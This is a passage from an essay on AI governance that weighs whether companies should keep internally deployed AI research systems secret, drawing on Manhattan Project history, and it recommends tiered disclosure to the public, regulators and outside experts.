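The strongest reason for a company to keep quiet is that news of its system could start a race. Franck and his colleagues also advised secrecy in 1945 if no international agreement was likely, and Hiroshima led Stalin to expand his atomic programme. Charnock and colleagues see the same danger on a smaller scale. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to move theirs too.

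This reason is weaker for AI than it was for the bomb, whose feasibility was a secret until Hiroshima. The leading AI companies already say openly that they are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and competitors are trying too. News that one of them had succeeded would add urgency but be less of a revelation. Details of the training method would help competitors more.

Secrecy can also hide a project from everyone except rivals, as it did with the Manhattan Project. Hatz cites Ord's conclusion that developers should not put off safety research until they are close to building powerful AI, because key ideas would leak and competitors would be close behind. She also cites research arguing that secrecy damages deliberation inside organisations and the trust needed for cooperation.

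Companies can reduce the danger of a race by disclosing different things to different people. An AI company could follow the example of the Smyth Report and tell the public that a system exists, roughly what it can do and how people supervise it, while keeping its training methods secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside experts, and publishing some facts later. In the March example, the company could have done this in November, when it started using the model and outsiders could still have influenced how it was used.

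A company has the strongest case for keeping its system secret when it is far ahead, has kept out spies, and could use the extra time to make the system safer. But it would have to be sure of all three, and even Groves misjudged how long the American lead in nuclear weapons would last.
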